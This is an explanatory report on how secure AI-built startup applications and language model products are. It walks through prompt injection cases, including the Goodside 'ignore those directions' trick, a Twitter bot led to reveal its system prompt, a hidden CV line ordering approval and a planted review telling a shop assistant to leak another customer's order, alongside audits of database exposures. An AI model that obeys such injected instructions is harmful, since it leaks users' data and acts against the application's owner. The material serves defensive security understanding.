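# How Secure Are Language Model Applications Built Quickly by Startups?

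## What is a language model application, and what can go wrong in one?

A large language model is a program that takes in text (the prompt) and continues it one small piece at a time. A language model application is a product that sends text to such a model and displays or acts on what comes back. Examples include customer-service chatbots, document summarizers and assistants that sort email. Few of the companies that make these products train their own models. Most rent one from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google and write the software around it.

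Renting a language model instead of building one lets very small teams launch quickly. Hamamoto (2026), in *I read all 236 companies in YC Summer 2026*, used the public directory of Y Combinator, an American program that funds very early startups, and found a median team size of two. About a third of the companies were tagged as AI. Coding models, which write software from a plain description, shorten the work further. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, collected 9,041 public projects that such models had written almost entirely, and the median project went from its first saved change to its last in a little over eight days. A team of two working at that pace is unlikely to include a security specialist, so much of the application's security depends on what the team's tools do by default.

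### One request, from browser to reply

Suppose three people run an online shop for bicycle parts and have added an assistant to the site. A customer logs in and asks where her order is and whether the new chain will fit her bike. Her message sets off eight steps.

1. Her browser sends the question to the shop's server. The customer wrote this text, and the shop has no grounds to trust it, because anyone can open an account and type anything. A visitor with modest skill can also change whatever else the browser sends, such as the customer number that travels with the question.
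2. The shop's server receives the question. The shop controls this program and trusts it. The server should work out who is asking from the login, never from a claim in the message. It also keeps the key that lets the shop use the model provider's service. If the shop had bought a ready-made chatbot, the seller would usually run another server at this point, and the shop would have to trust that too.
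3. The server starts the prompt with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions: discuss bicycles only, stay polite, never promise a refund. The developer wrote these, and the shop trusts them.
4. The server adds reference material. It searches the shop's own pages for passages about chains and copies the best matches into the prompt (the trade name is retrieval-augmented generation). Shop staff wrote the product descriptions. Strangers wrote the customer reviews further down the same pages, and a careless search copies both.
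5. The model receives the whole prompt and produces text. The shop trusts the provider to run the model properly. It cannot extend that trust to the output, since a stranger's review may have shaped it.
6. The output contains a tool call. A tool is a function that the developer lets the model use, and the model uses it by writing out the function's name and the details, here a request to look up order 4417. The shop's server then runs the function. Nobody at the shop wrote this request, so the server ought to check it as it would check a request from a stranger.
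7. The database returns the order. It holds the orders of every customer and often accepts whatever the shop's server asks of it. Some check, in the tool or in the database, has to confirm that order 4417 belongs to the customer who is asking.
8. The order details go back to the model as more text, the model writes a reply, and the browser displays it. The customer will probably believe the reply, because it comes from the shop.

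An agent is an application in which the model repeats steps 5 to 7, choosing each tool call based on the last result.

*When AI Meets the Web* (Kaya, Landerer and colleagues, 2025), a study of chatbot plugins on public websites, treats the model provider and the developer as trusted, and either the user or whoever wrote the outside material as untrusted. But by step 5, text from all of them is in a single prompt.

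### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

The programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the usual name for this problem, "prompt injection", in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. In September 2022, he described a trick that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to translate a sentence into French. The sentence was an order to ignore those directions and output a taunt, and the model output the taunt. Willison traced the problem to developers building prompts by joining their own words to a stranger's.

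Willison compared this with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. SQL is the language programs use to query a database. If a program pastes whatever a visitor types as a user name into its query, a visitor can type a name that ends the query early and adds a command to delete the table. A parameterized query prevents this by sending the command and the user name separately, so the database never treats the name as a command. Willison hoped for a model that would accept instructions and data separately in the same way. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with the models of the day.

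David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the fix for SQL injection does not work for prompt injection. A database engine handles commands and stored values separately, so a programmer can prevent values from being run as commands. Inside a language model "there is only ever 'next token'", where a token is a small piece of text. The model computes a likely continuation of all the text before it, and no part of that computation is reserved for commands.

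Providers try to teach models the difference by training them to give the system prompt more authority than a user's message, and a user's message more than a retrieved page. Developers also put marks around outside text and warn the model not to obey it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) rates such marks and warnings as useful practice but not a hard security boundary. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) proves that perfect prevention is impossible in models that turn instructions and data into the same kind of internal numbers, with nothing in the architecture to keep them apart. The proof doesn't rule out perfect prevention in a different architecture, or a defense that stops most attacks in these models. For a startup, the practical question is what the remaining attacks can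 reach.

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct if the attacker types it into the application. In the same month as Willison's post, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that used GPT-3 to answer any tweet about remote work, and people attacked it this way by tweeting at it to ignore its instructions. The bot recited its system prompt to one of them and answered another with a threat to overthrow the president.

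Prompt injection is indirect if the text arrives in a web page, a document or a tool result. David C's example is a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's model to approve the CV for interview. The recruiter uses the application, and the applicant never touches it. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They showed that Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, could pick up instructions from the page a user had open even when the text was invisible to the user. An attacker could also email the text to an assistant that reads mail, or plant a short instruction that makes the model fetch a longer one. They listed possible consequences, from data theft to a worm that spreads when an email assistant forwards the hostile message. Their evidence is a set of demonstrations on real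 products and test applications, so it shows that the attacks were possible but not how often they succeed.

Sources define prompt injection differently. An early edition of *LLM01*, an entry in the ranked list of risks published by the nonprofit Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), treated "jailbreaking" as another name for direct prompt injection. Kaya and colleagues distinguish the two, describing a jailbreak as a user getting around the model provider's rules, which need not involve an application developer. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP's 2026 definition also covers legitimate users whose input changes the model's behavior in ways the developer did not intend.

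### Three families of failure

Much of what can go wrong in the bicycle shop has little to do with the model. Access control is the set of checks that decide which user may read or change which data. If the shop's order page shows any order to anyone who types its number, a customer can read another customer's address by changing one digit. This flaw would exist even if the shop had never added an assistant. Many quickly built sites let the browser query the database almost directly and rely on row-level security, a set of database rules that limit each user to certain rows of a table. If those rules are missing or too loose, one visitor can read everyone's rows.

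The other common flaw around the model is careless handling of secrets, which are credentials, such as API keys or tokens, that give access to whoever holds them. Deng and colleagues describe a project in which the coding model stored an OpenAI key in the program's code, as the project's instruction file specified, under a cipher that shifts each character by a place or two. Anyone who found the code could shift the characters back and run up charges on the owner's account.

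Hostile text is a separate kind of problem because an attack can work even when the shop's code has no ordinary flaws, such as a missing check or a leaked key. For example, an attacker could write a review that tells the assistant to recommend a rival's shop.

The remaining family of problems causes damage through the model's tools. OWASP uses the term "excessive agency" for a model with more functions, permissions or autonomy than its job requires, and moved it from sixth place to third in the 2026 list. A related entry, "improper output handling", covers programs that pass a model's output to a database, a command line or a web page without checking it. David C recommends assuming the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to every tool the model can call. That access is harmful even if the assistant can only look up orders, and far more so if it can also issue refunds or run code.

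The families often occur together in one attack. Suppose a review on the chain's page contains a hidden instruction for the assistant to also look up order 4418 and include the address in its answer. The hostile text starts the attack and the order tool carries it out, but the tool returns the address only if it fails to check whose order it is. An ordinary access check, which web developers have known how to write for decades, would stop this attack even if the model followed the hidden instruction.

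### Applications that contain a model, and applications that a model wrote

Reports on startup security draw on both language model applications and AI-written applications. In an AI-written application, a coding model wrote almost all of the code, often after the owner described the product in plain language ("vibe coding"). Deng and colleagues count a project as AI-written only if a coding tool made its first saved change, made at least 90% of the later changes, and wrote at least 90% of the lines of code. An AI-written application, such as a hairdresser's booking page, may contain no language model.

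Combining figures for applications that contain a model with figures for applications written by one gives misleading results. Help Net Security's *Hundreds of AI-powered iOS apps found exposing credentials* reports that 282 of 444 iPhone apps exposed usable credentials or access to the systems behind them. All 444 contained a model, whether people or AI had written their code. *Echoes of AI Exposure*, from the security vendor RedHunt Labs, describes a scan of about 130,000 sites made with services that generate websites from a description, a fifth of which leaked at least one secret. Those sites count as AI-written, and an unknown share contain a model. The term "injection" is also ambiguous. In the audit of 200 AI-written applications by Deng and colleagues, it refers to older attacks on databases and web pages, so a high count in that category gives no information about prompt injection.

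At young companies, applications that contain language models and applications written by them overlap, partly because the same tools do both. Lovable, for example, generates and hosts an application from a plain-language request. According to its *AI features for your app*, it can also add a chatbot or document assistant when the owner asks, and the setting that allows this is on by default. Its rival Replit gives paying customers access to models without requiring them to obtain a key. Founders also use coding models. In March 2025, LeadDev reported a statement by Y Combinator's chief executive that AI had written about 95% of the code at roughly a quarter of the startups in the accelerator's latest batch. That figure is old for this field, and Hamamoto's 2026 count does not cover who wrote the code.

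Nobody can yet say how many applications are both written by AI and call a language model, because each way of counting detects one property and misses the other. Kaya and colleagues found chatbots by searching web pages for traces of chatbot plugins, which don't show who wrote the site. Deng and colleagues identified AI-written code from marks that coding tools leave in a project's history, but they don't report how many of the projects call a model. Startups usually keep that history private, and their model calls may be just as hard to detect. Lovable, for example, routes them through the server, which protects the key but also hides the model from outside scans. RedHunt Labs found leaked keys for OpenAI and Google's Gemini models, so some AI-written sites evidently use a model, but its count would miss any site that handles its key properly.

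### Flaws, exposures and breaches

A flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake in code or settings that someone could exploit. CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is the public catalogue of known flaws, and each entry has a number. CVSS (the Common Vulnerability Scoring System) rates a flaw's severity from 0 to 10, based on factors such as whether an attacker can exploit it over the internet, whether the attack requires a login, and how much data it exposes. Scores of 7.0 or higher are rated high, and scores of 9.0 or higher are rated critical. CVE-2025-48757, for example, has a score of 9.3. It describes inadequate row-level security in the databases behind sites generated by Lovable, which let visitors reach users' data without logging in.

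A severity rating is not always a CVSS score. In the audit by Deng and colleagues, two reviewers rated each flaw from low to critical using OWASP's own criteria. A small company's flaws may also never enter the catalogue, which grew up around software that customers install and must update. A startup can fix a flaw in its own website on its own server without telling anyone.

Outsiders who find a flaw normally follow responsible disclosure, which means reporting it privately to the maker, allowing time for a fix, and publishing afterward. The process depends on makers fixing the flaw and on outsiders giving them enough detail to do so. After Kaya and colleagues reported their findings, the maker of the most widely used plugin issued critical fixes, but many other plugins remained vulnerable. In Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), the app builders Lovable and Base44 object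 that the security firm Red Access had not given them the addresses of the applications it called exposed.

An exposure means that outsiders can reach data or functions, whether or not anyone has. It can happen without any error in the code. Base44 told Axios that the owners of two of the supposedly exposed applications had made them public on purpose. A scan from outside cannot show whether the owner meant a page to be open, so counts of exposed applications may include some that are working as intended. A breach occurs only when someone obtains or changes data without permission. In the bicycle shop, the missing check on order numbers is a flaw, a customer list at a public web address is an exposure, and a stranger's download of that list is a breach.

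Published tallies often blur these distinctions. OWASP (2026) tested its latest ranking against thousands of "real-world incidents". Invicti, a security vendor, reports in its analysis of the list, *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), that the 7,714 records came from public vulnerability databases, so many are probably reported flaws rather than break-ins. Prompt injection would have missed the top ten on those records alone, but it came first because practitioners' votes carried three-quarters of the weight. OWASP attributes the low count to teams working hard to prevent injection, which leaves few clear cases to reach the databases. That may be right for large companies with security staff, but it is less convincing for a team of two, where a low count could equally mean that attackers had easier ways in or that nobody kept logs that would have shown an attack.

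## How many of these applications have serious flaws?

Few of a small company's flaws reach the public databases, so counting them requires examining the applications directly. Deng and colleagues examined 200 AI-written applications that were live on the internet and found at least one exploitable flaw in 182 (91%). The sample included AI-written applications whether or not they contained a language model.

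### How the audit worked

The researchers searched GitHub, a public site for sharing code, for traces left by Lovable and by Claude Code, Anthropic's command-line coding agent. They found 74,800 projects. Removing tutorials, projects with almost no documentation, and very small or very large ones left 38,078. Their 90% test for AI authorship cut the number to 9,041. Of these, 8,695 were web applications, and 984 of those had a working public address. They drew 200 of the 984 at random.

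Four automated auditors then read the code of each application. The researchers made the four by pairing two coding agents (Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6, and GitHub Copilot running GPT-5.3-Codex) with two sets of security-review instructions, so that one auditor might catch what another missed. Together they reported 11,150 flaws, which the researchers narrowed down in three steps:

1. They merged duplicate reports and dropped flaws that a person, not the AI, had introduced. This left 2,125 candidates.
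2. Another agent traced whether text from a user could actually reach the faulty line, looked for checks along the way, and tried a harmless version of the attack on the live site. This left 1,287.
3. Two of the authors separately read the code and examined the live site, and kept a flaw only if both judged it exploitable. This left 1,186.

Many of the candidates removed in the first cut were duplicates, since four auditors could report the same flaw. The later cuts removed 44% of the distinct candidates, so publishing the unchecked output of automated auditors like these would considerably overstate the number of flaws.

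### What the audit found

The 182 applications with flaws had a median of six flaws each. The two reviewers rated 18.5% of all the flaws critical and 47.3% high, a total of 65.8%.

The 91% figure includes every application with at least one flaw, however minor. Deng and colleagues do not give the share with a serious flaw, meaning one rated critical or high, but a minimum can be calculated from their counts. They found 339 access control flaws in 128 applications, and only 71 of those flaws were rated medium or low. Those 71 flaws could be spread over at most 71 applications, so at least 57 applications had a serious access control flaw. The share with a serious flaw of any kind is therefore between 28.5% and 91%. It is probably near the top of that range, because a typical affected application had six flaws and two-thirds of all flaws were serious.

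Three kinds of flaw made up 60% of the total:

- **Broken access control** affected 64% of the applications. One was a healthcare provider's platform that exposed a large volume of customer information.
- **Injection** of the older kind, such as SQL injection, affected 54%. One such flaw let an attacker run commands on an application's server and take full control of it.
- **Authentication failures**, meaning missing or ineffective checks on who is logging in, affected 51.5%. In one application, the login code looked up the visitor's email address and let the visitor in without checking a password. A note in the code said to add the check later.

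Just over half of all the flaws, and 77% of the access control flaws, were in code that runs on the server. Outsiders cannot read this code, unlike the code a site sends to their browser, so they would have to find these flaws by sending requests and studying the replies.

Larger applications had more flaws, but fewer for each thousand lines of code:

| Lines of code | Applications | Flaws per application | Flaws per 1,000 lines |
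|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 5,000 | 15 | 2.13 | 0.85 |
| 5,000 to 8,000 | 78 | 4.31 | 0.67 |
| 8,000 to 20,000 | 83 | 6.28 | 0.53 |
| Over 20,000 | 24 | 12.38 | 0.22 |

Deng and colleagues conclude that nobody should assume a small application is safe because it has little code. The fall in the last column has at least two possible explanations. Large projects may contain more code that doesn't affect security, such as page layouts, or auditors may miss more when they have more to read. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and the first row is based on only 15 applications.

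### What the audit may have missed

The researchers checked for missed flaws in two ways. In the first, two security researchers who had no part in designing the method reviewed 20 of the projects without seeing the earlier results, and found nothing that the audit had missed. Deng and colleagues infer a miss rate below 15% from the "rule of three", under which zero failures in *n* trials implies a true failure rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. For 20 projects, that limit is 15%. Because each trial is a whole project, the limit applies to the share of projects in which such a reviewer would find something new. It doesn't cover flaws that both people and automated auditors tend to overlook.

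For the second check, Deng and colleagues ran the method on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop that OWASP maintains, and it found 95.7% of the known flaws. That score may be inflated, because the models behind the auditors could have learned about many of these flaws in training. Some of the flaws became public after the models' training ended, but the researchers give no separate score for those.

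False positives are less of a worry, since two people had to agree on every flaw. Claude Code wrote many of the applications and also served as an auditor, so it could have overlooked the same kinds of flaws it introduced. The researchers used a second agent from a different company partly for this reason.

The audit's bigger limits concern which applications it covered. All of them have public code, and most startups keep theirs private. All carry traces of Claude Code or Lovable, so the results may not hold for other tools, although the main findings were similar when the researchers analyzed the two groups separately. The data don't show whether a project belongs to a startup, a student or a hobbyist, or whether it has any users. The audit also has no comparison group of human-written applications, so it shows that flaws are common in AI-written applications but not whether they are more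 common than in applications written by people.

### Why OWASP's rates are not a fair comparison

OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) covers web applications of every kind and is separate from OWASP's ranking for language models. It gives a rate of about 3.7% for broken access control, while the rate in the audit is 64%. Deng and colleagues print OWASP's rates next to their own but warn against comparing them directly, because the two datasets differ so much in scope and in how the testers looked for flaws.

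OWASP collected data on more than 2.8 million applications, mostly donated by companies that sell security testing or consulting. Many of those applications probably belong to organizations that pay for testing, which people building weekend projects rarely do. For each type of weakness, the donors reported how many applications they had tested and how many had it. OWASP describes the 3.7% figure as an average. If it is an average over the 40 types of weakness in the category, the share of applications with at least one of them would be higher.

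The donors also relied heavily on automated tests, which are poor at finding access control flaws. A scanner can detect that a shop's website returned order 4418, but it has no information about whose order that is. *Vibe Coding and Web Application Security* (Andročec, 2026) lists this as a main weakness of tools that test a running application. Deng and colleagues had agents and people read the source code, where a missing access check is visible.

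Injection ranks second and authentication failures third by share of applications affected in their sample, compared with fifth and eighth in OWASP's data. They conclude only that AI-written code may be relatively weak in those areas.

### A test that found no SQL injection

A test from December 2025 seems to contradict the injection figure. Tenzai, a security startup, had five coding agents (Cursor, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Replit and Devin) each build the same three web applications. According to the researchers' summary in the program of the security conference AppSec Day Israel (2026), the prompts specified the features and programming tools but gave no security instructions. The researchers looked for flaws with three code scanners and two attacking agents, and a person verified every finding. They count 70 flaws across the 15 applications, while SecurityWeek's *Vibe Coding Tested*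 gives 69. Either way, the average is under five per application, a little below the 5.9 in the audit by Deng and colleagues.

None of the 15 applications had an exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting flaw. Cross-site scripting lets an attacker put a script into a page that other people then open. The agents consistently used parameterized queries, which protect against SQL injection. They often failed to clean up what users typed, but the frameworks they used to build pages kept that text from running as code.

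Other flaws were also common. Each of the five agents built an application with a request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make the server fetch any address they choose, possibly including internal systems. Four of the five let customers order a negative number of items. The agents handled simple permission rules reasonably well but struggled with more complex ones, even though the prompts spelled them out. The applications had almost no standard protections, such as limits on login attempts. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that Tenzai had hoped to find out which tool was the most secure, but its researcher Ori David told them there was no real winner and that all five did "a pretty bad job."

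Injection affected 54% of the applications in one study and, in its best-known forms, none in the other, partly because the two studies counted different things. Deng and colleagues used OWASP's injection category, which has more than 30 entries in MITRE's official list, *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A05:2025*. The list includes SQL injection and cross-site scripting, but also command injection and "improper input validation," a very general weakness. An application could therefore count toward the 54% without having SQL injection or cross-site scripting, the flaws that Tenzai reported as absent.

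This can't explain the whole gap. Nearly half of the 199 injection flaws that Deng and colleagues found were in code that runs in the browser, where cross-site scripting is the most likely form. In one of their examples, a page writes outside text into itself without making it safe. Tenzai looked for flaws like that and found none.

Tenzai may have found no such flaw partly by chance, because its 15 applications came from only three specifications, and agents given the same specification tend to make similar choices. If 54% of all AI-written applications had such a flaw, the probability of finding none in 15 independently chosen ones would be less than one in 100,000. If Tenzai's sample is treated as three applications, the probability is about one in ten.

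The most plausible remaining explanation is that the applications were built differently. Tenzai's researchers wrote precise requirements and chose the programming tools, including frameworks that block cross-site scripting by default. The owners of the GitHub projects made their own choices or left them to the agent, and most of the projects went through at least 25 rounds of changes. Deng and colleagues trace some of the flaws to later changes that added a protection in one place but missed others.

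Andročec's results fit this explanation. He had Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.8, build two versions of each of six small web applications, using a single prompt per version. Only one of the two prompts included a general list of security requirements. Of the 75 flaws he confirmed in the 12 programs, only four (5%) were injection flaws, compared with 17% in the audit of live projects.

*Vibe Coding in Practice* (2025) provides thin evidence of the same pattern in products that have been through real development. It describes a scan that reported both command injection and cross-site scripting among seven early versions of AI-written products. The scan used a single automated scanner, and the audit by Deng and colleagues shows that many reports from automated auditors can fail a closer check. No study has yet tested the explanation directly, for example by auditing the same applications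 on their first day and again after a month of changes.

Andročec also shows how much the share of serious flaws depends on what the researcher counts. Only 13 of the 75 flaws he found, or 17%, were of critical or high severity, compared with 65.8% for Deng and colleagues. But 48 of the 75 were configuration problems such as missing security headers, and some came from the neutral test environment he set up for every program. All 13 serious flaws were in the six applications whose prompts did not mention security.

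The studies' findings are more consistent on access control. It was the most common category of flaw in the audit of 200 applications, the second most common in Andročec's test, and a weak point for all five agents Tenzai tested. All five also produced a request forgery flaw, which OWASP now counts as an access control problem.

### What a representative sample would need

None of these results gives the rate of serious flaws in startups' applications. To measure it, researchers would need a list of startups that doesn't depend on how secure or visible their products are, such as a company register or an accelerator's full directory. They would draw companies from it at random and report how many refused or could not be reached, since companies that agree to an audit may be more careful than those that decline. They would need permission to read the server's code and log in as several different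 users, because access control flaws are hard to find any other way. They would also record whether AI wrote each product's code and whether the product contains a language model, and audit some larger companies in the same way. With 200 products, a measured rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about seven percentage points.

No published study appears to meet all of these conditions. The closest to a random sample of new products is probably Will V.'s *I analyzed web app security on 1000 Product Hunt URLs*, which scanned 1,000 random addresses from Product Hunt, a website where makers announce new products. The scan graded surface settings, such as connection encryption and security headers, and most sites scored between C and B. He notes that the grades mostly reflect the encryption, so a site could score well and still show every customer's orders to anyone who requested them. The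 sample also does not separate out products that AI wrote or that contain a model.

Larger scans test applications more deeply, but their samples are less random. Escape's *Methodology* reports that the security vendor found more than 2,000 flaws in about 5,600 applications made with app builders. Roughly 4,000 of the applications came from Lovable's launch directory, and others came from internet-wide searches and Reddit posts, so the sample probably overrepresents products that their makers promote. Escape calls its results a lower bound because it excluded sites that looked educational or health-related, for legal and ethical reasons, and used only tests that could not disrupt a live site. The number of flaws also doesn't show what share of applications have them, because one application can have many.

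The best evidence on language model applications made by startups comes from a much smaller test. In *We hacked Y Combinator's AI agents*, Brandel (2025) describes trying to break into all 16 publicly accessible agents from the accelerator's spring 2025 batch. He succeeded with seven, each in under 30 minutes. Across the seven, he was able to read users' data, run his own code on a company's systems and take over databases. These products all definitely came from startups and contained a model, and he tested a fixed group instead of picking easy targets.

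Seven out of 16 is 44%, but with so few products the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 70%. The figure also depends on one person's skill and patience, and another attacker might have broken into some of the nine products that Brandel could not. His company sells security testing for AI agents, which gave him a reason to publicize a high number. The test took place in April 2025. Brandel says the founders have since fixed the flaws, and both the models and the tools for building agents have changed a great deal.

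## How do these applications leak data without anyone attacking the model?

Access control was a weak point in each of the audits. In quickly built products, it often fails at the row-level security rules that control what a visitor's browser can access in a hosted database. Someone who finds a database with missing or loose rules doesn't have to trick a model to get data, and the application may not contain a model at all.

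### A public key and a single barrier

The bicycle shop ran its own server, which took the browser's request and queried the database itself. Suppose the owners had instead asked Lovable for a site where customers can look up their orders. Lovable would quite likely have put the orders in Supabase, a hosted database service that Cornelißen (2026), in *Lovable-Apps*, describes as the one it connects most often. The order page would then work like this:

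1. The coding model creates an orders table. Supabase provides a ready-made interface through which programs on the internet can query it.
2. The coding model writes the page. Every visitor's browser downloads the page's code, which contains the address of the database and a public key.
3. A customer logs in. Her browser sends the key and proof of her login straight to the database, and asks for her orders.
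4. The database checks whether visitors of her kind (anonymous or logged in) may use the table at all. Then it applies the table's row-level security rules, which determine the rows she may see.
5. The database returns those rows, and the page displays them.

The sample code on Supabase's home page takes only a few lines to connect with the address and the key, request every column of a to-do table and display the result.

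The key in step 2 identifies the project, and Supabase intends browsers to carry it, so finding it in a page's code is not a leak. According to Supabase's *Aikido*, a page about a scanning product, this design's safety depends on correct row-level security, because any visitor can use the key to exploit a mistake in the rules. The shop has no server of its own to catch a bad request that those rules allow.

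If the orders table has no rules, a stranger can copy the request from step 3, remove the part that limits it to one customer, and receive every order in the shop. Depending on the permissions, the stranger may also be able to change the orders. The owners could easily miss this in testing, because the page requests only the logged-in customer's orders and so displays the right ones.

### Why the rules are missing or too loose

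Antipov (2026), in *ИИ собрал приложение, но забыл закрыть базу*, an article on a Russian security news site, explains how a table can end up with no access rules. Supabase turns on row-level security for tables created in its control panel, but scripts and outside tools can create tables without using that panel. Coding agents often work by script, so an agent can create the tables, connect the page and deliver a working application without restricting what each kind of visitor may do. Knight (2026), in *Supabase rebuilds its backend for agent-native governance*, reports that AI agents create 60% of Supabase's new databases. Supabase tightened its defaults for new tables during 2026, but existing tables keep the access they had.

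The owner often lacks the technical knowledge to notice the omission. Lovable reports that 80% of the people who build with it come from non-technical backgrounds.

A database can leak data even when it has access rules. Many sites let everyone read the table of user profiles so that pages can show names and pictures. Abbi Labs' *Does your public profiles table hand out everyone's email?* (2026) points out that row-level security limits rows, not columns. If the table also holds email addresses and phone numbers, anyone who can read a profile can request those too, even though the page never displays them. The usual fix is to move the private columns to a separate table.

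Another mistake is to check that a visitor has logged in without checking who the visitor is. *Researchers found 35,578 Grok-built apps open to strangers* (Popular AI, 2026) describes a test of this by the security firm Claroc. The firm used Grok Build, a feature of the Grok chatbot that writes an application from a prompt and publishes it, to make a customer list for a four-person sales team. The application included a Google sign-in, but an account that nobody had invited could read, edit and delete the customer records, which Claroc had made up for the test.

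Sometimes an application's access check is reversed, so it blocks legitimate users and lets anonymous visitors in. Rankiteo's *Supabase Vendor Cyber Rating & Cyber Score*, a risk profile prepared for insurers, describes this flaw in an application for writing exam questions and managing grades that Lovable had featured on its Discover page. Anonymous visitors could read personal data, alter grades and delete accounts. The application held data on more than 18,000 users, including 870 complete personal records. Taimur Khan, an entrepreneur, found 16 flaws in it, six of them critical, and demonstrated the exposure in February 2026. Rankiteo lists theft of the data as possible, not established.

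### Counting the open databases

CVE-2025-48757, the Lovable flaw described earlier, is this same failure repeated across many sites. According to the catalogue entry, reproduced in Intruder's *CVE-2025-48757* (2025), outsiders could read and change data on sites generated up to April 15, 2025. Lovable disputes the entry, arguing that its customers accept responsibility for their own data.

The entry gives no count of affected sites. Social media posts that Intruder collects alongside it describe a March 2025 scan of 1,645 applications from Lovable's showcase. The researcher found 303 open tables or similar access points across 170 of the applications (10.3%). The exposed data included names, addresses, debts and API keys. The applications were written by AI, but the posts don't report how many contained a model. The scan found exposed data but did not show that anyone had misused it.

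UpGuard, a security company, published the results of a much larger scan in September 2026. It gathered about 300,000 web domains that showed signs of using Supabase, looked for each site's public key in its code, and used the key to request a table called "users" from the database. If no such table existed, the database sometimes returned the name of another available table. UpGuard found 16,326 databases with readable tables, or about 5.4% of the domains. Abbi Labs, citing UpGuard, says 9,104 of them held personal data.

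UpGuard did not download all of these databases. According to Antipov, it mostly inspected the names of tables and columns to judge what kind of information each database held, so some of the 9,104 might contain only test entries. It looked more closely at a few to confirm that the data was real:

- A service for creators of adult content exposed records on 65,467 users, including details from identity documents, and more than 100,000 private messages.
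- A service that receives one-time login codes exposed more than 100,000 text messages, some of them ordinary conversations between strangers.
- A company that helps people move to Canada exposed nearly 5,000 client records, with 884 passwords in readable form.
- A database connected to an African country's consular service exposed the personal details and addresses of 25,000 people.

UpGuard notified the owners where it had confirmed a substantial exposure, and Antipov's account includes no evidence that anyone else had taken the data.

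The 5.4% figure probably underestimates the share of Supabase sites with an open table. A shop whose open table is called "customers" would be counted only if the database happened to suggest that name, and UpGuard could not test a site whose key it failed to find. The figure is also not specific to AI-written applications, because the sample includes any site that uses Supabase, and professional developers use it too. Loupia (2026), in *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, nevertheless reports that the researchers blame applications designed by AI coding agents.

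### A worked example: one count, four percentages

In November 2026, the Hamburg security firm Crissy Field published a study of Lovable applications with the newspaper Handelsblatt. The firm searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 159,041 Lovable projects from December 2025 to September 2026. It examined only the 34,545 that stored their data in Supabase. On 24,664 of these sites, the first page load delivered database entries to a visitor who had not logged in. The entries included email addresses on 7,403 sites.

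The 7,403 can produce very different headlines, depending on the total that a writer divides it by:

| Total | Size | 7,403 as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that sent database entries before any login | 24,664 | 30.0% |
| Projects that use Supabase | 34,545 | 21.4% |
| All Lovable projects in the archive | 159,041 | 4.7% |
| All Lovable projects created by September 2026 | over 70 million | about 0.01% |

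The total in the last row comes from Sacra, a research firm that follows private companies. It is useless as a denominator because Crissy Field saw only about 0.2% of those projects, and many were probably never published. The 4.7% has a milder form of the same problem because it counts as safe all 124,496 archived projects without Supabase, which Crissy Field did not examine. Some surely are safe, since a page without a database has no rows to leak, but others may keep their data elsewhere. For someone who runs a Lovable application on Supabase, 21.4% is the most relevant figure.

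Even 21.4% is not a leak rate, because data can be public on purpose. An online catalogue, for example, works by sending database entries to anonymous visitors. According to the study, some of the email addresses were public contact details or test data. A florist's site that keeps its own contact address in a database would count toward the 7,403.

Other features of the method lower the figure. A table of passport numbers without email addresses would not count, and the firm reported only what it had retrieved. Its further read-only requests found more than 1,000 records with passport numbers, a forum with over 80,000 profiles and 200,000 chat messages, and 280,000 emails from one company to its customers. Nobody has checked enough of the 7,403 by hand to tell whether the errors cancel out. The archive is also not a representative sample of Lovable's applications, and Crissy Field sells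 security reviews.

Handelsblatt reported that thieves could have exploited the weakness for at least a year. Cornelißen's summary of the study describes no case in which they did.

Comparisons between scans need the same care. The 2025 scan flagged 10.3% of Lovable applications and Crissy Field's 2026 scan flagged 21.4%, but the first drew on a showcase and counted open tables, while the second started from projects that use Supabase and counted email addresses. Cornelißen also mentions Christopher Helm's May 2026 check of 670 German websites, which found almost half of their Supabase databases open. That is about nine times UpGuard's share, but differences in sampling and in the definition of "open" could account for much of the gap.

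Vendors' headline figures need the same scrutiny. Symbiotic Security's *We Scanned 1,072 Vibe Coded Apps, 98% Had Security Flaws!* (2026) covers AI-written applications that use Supabase, made with Lovable, Replit and three similar tools. The 98% includes applications with any finding, and half of the 6,185 findings were low severity or informational. Critical flaws appeared in 16% of sites. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports that one in five organizations is exposed to systemic risks in AI-written applications. A company with a hundred such applications could be included in that figure because of one.

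### Applications that anyone can open

Some applications leak data even when their database rules are correct. An employee makes a tool for colleagues, publishes it, and leaves it open to anyone who has the address.

The Israeli security firm Red Access told Axios in May 2026 that, while looking for unauthorized use of AI tools among its customers' staff, it had found 380,000 publicly accessible "assets" made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. It said about 5,000 of them, or 1.3%, contained sensitive corporate data. On some of these services, applications were public unless their owners changed the setting, and search engines had indexed many of them.

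It is unclear what the 5,000 refers to. Axios uses the figure for applications with sensitive contents, but PPC Land (2026), which relays WIRED's report on the same research, describes more than 5,000 applications with essentially no authentication or other security controls. If WIRED's version is right, the number with sensitive contents could be well below 5,000.

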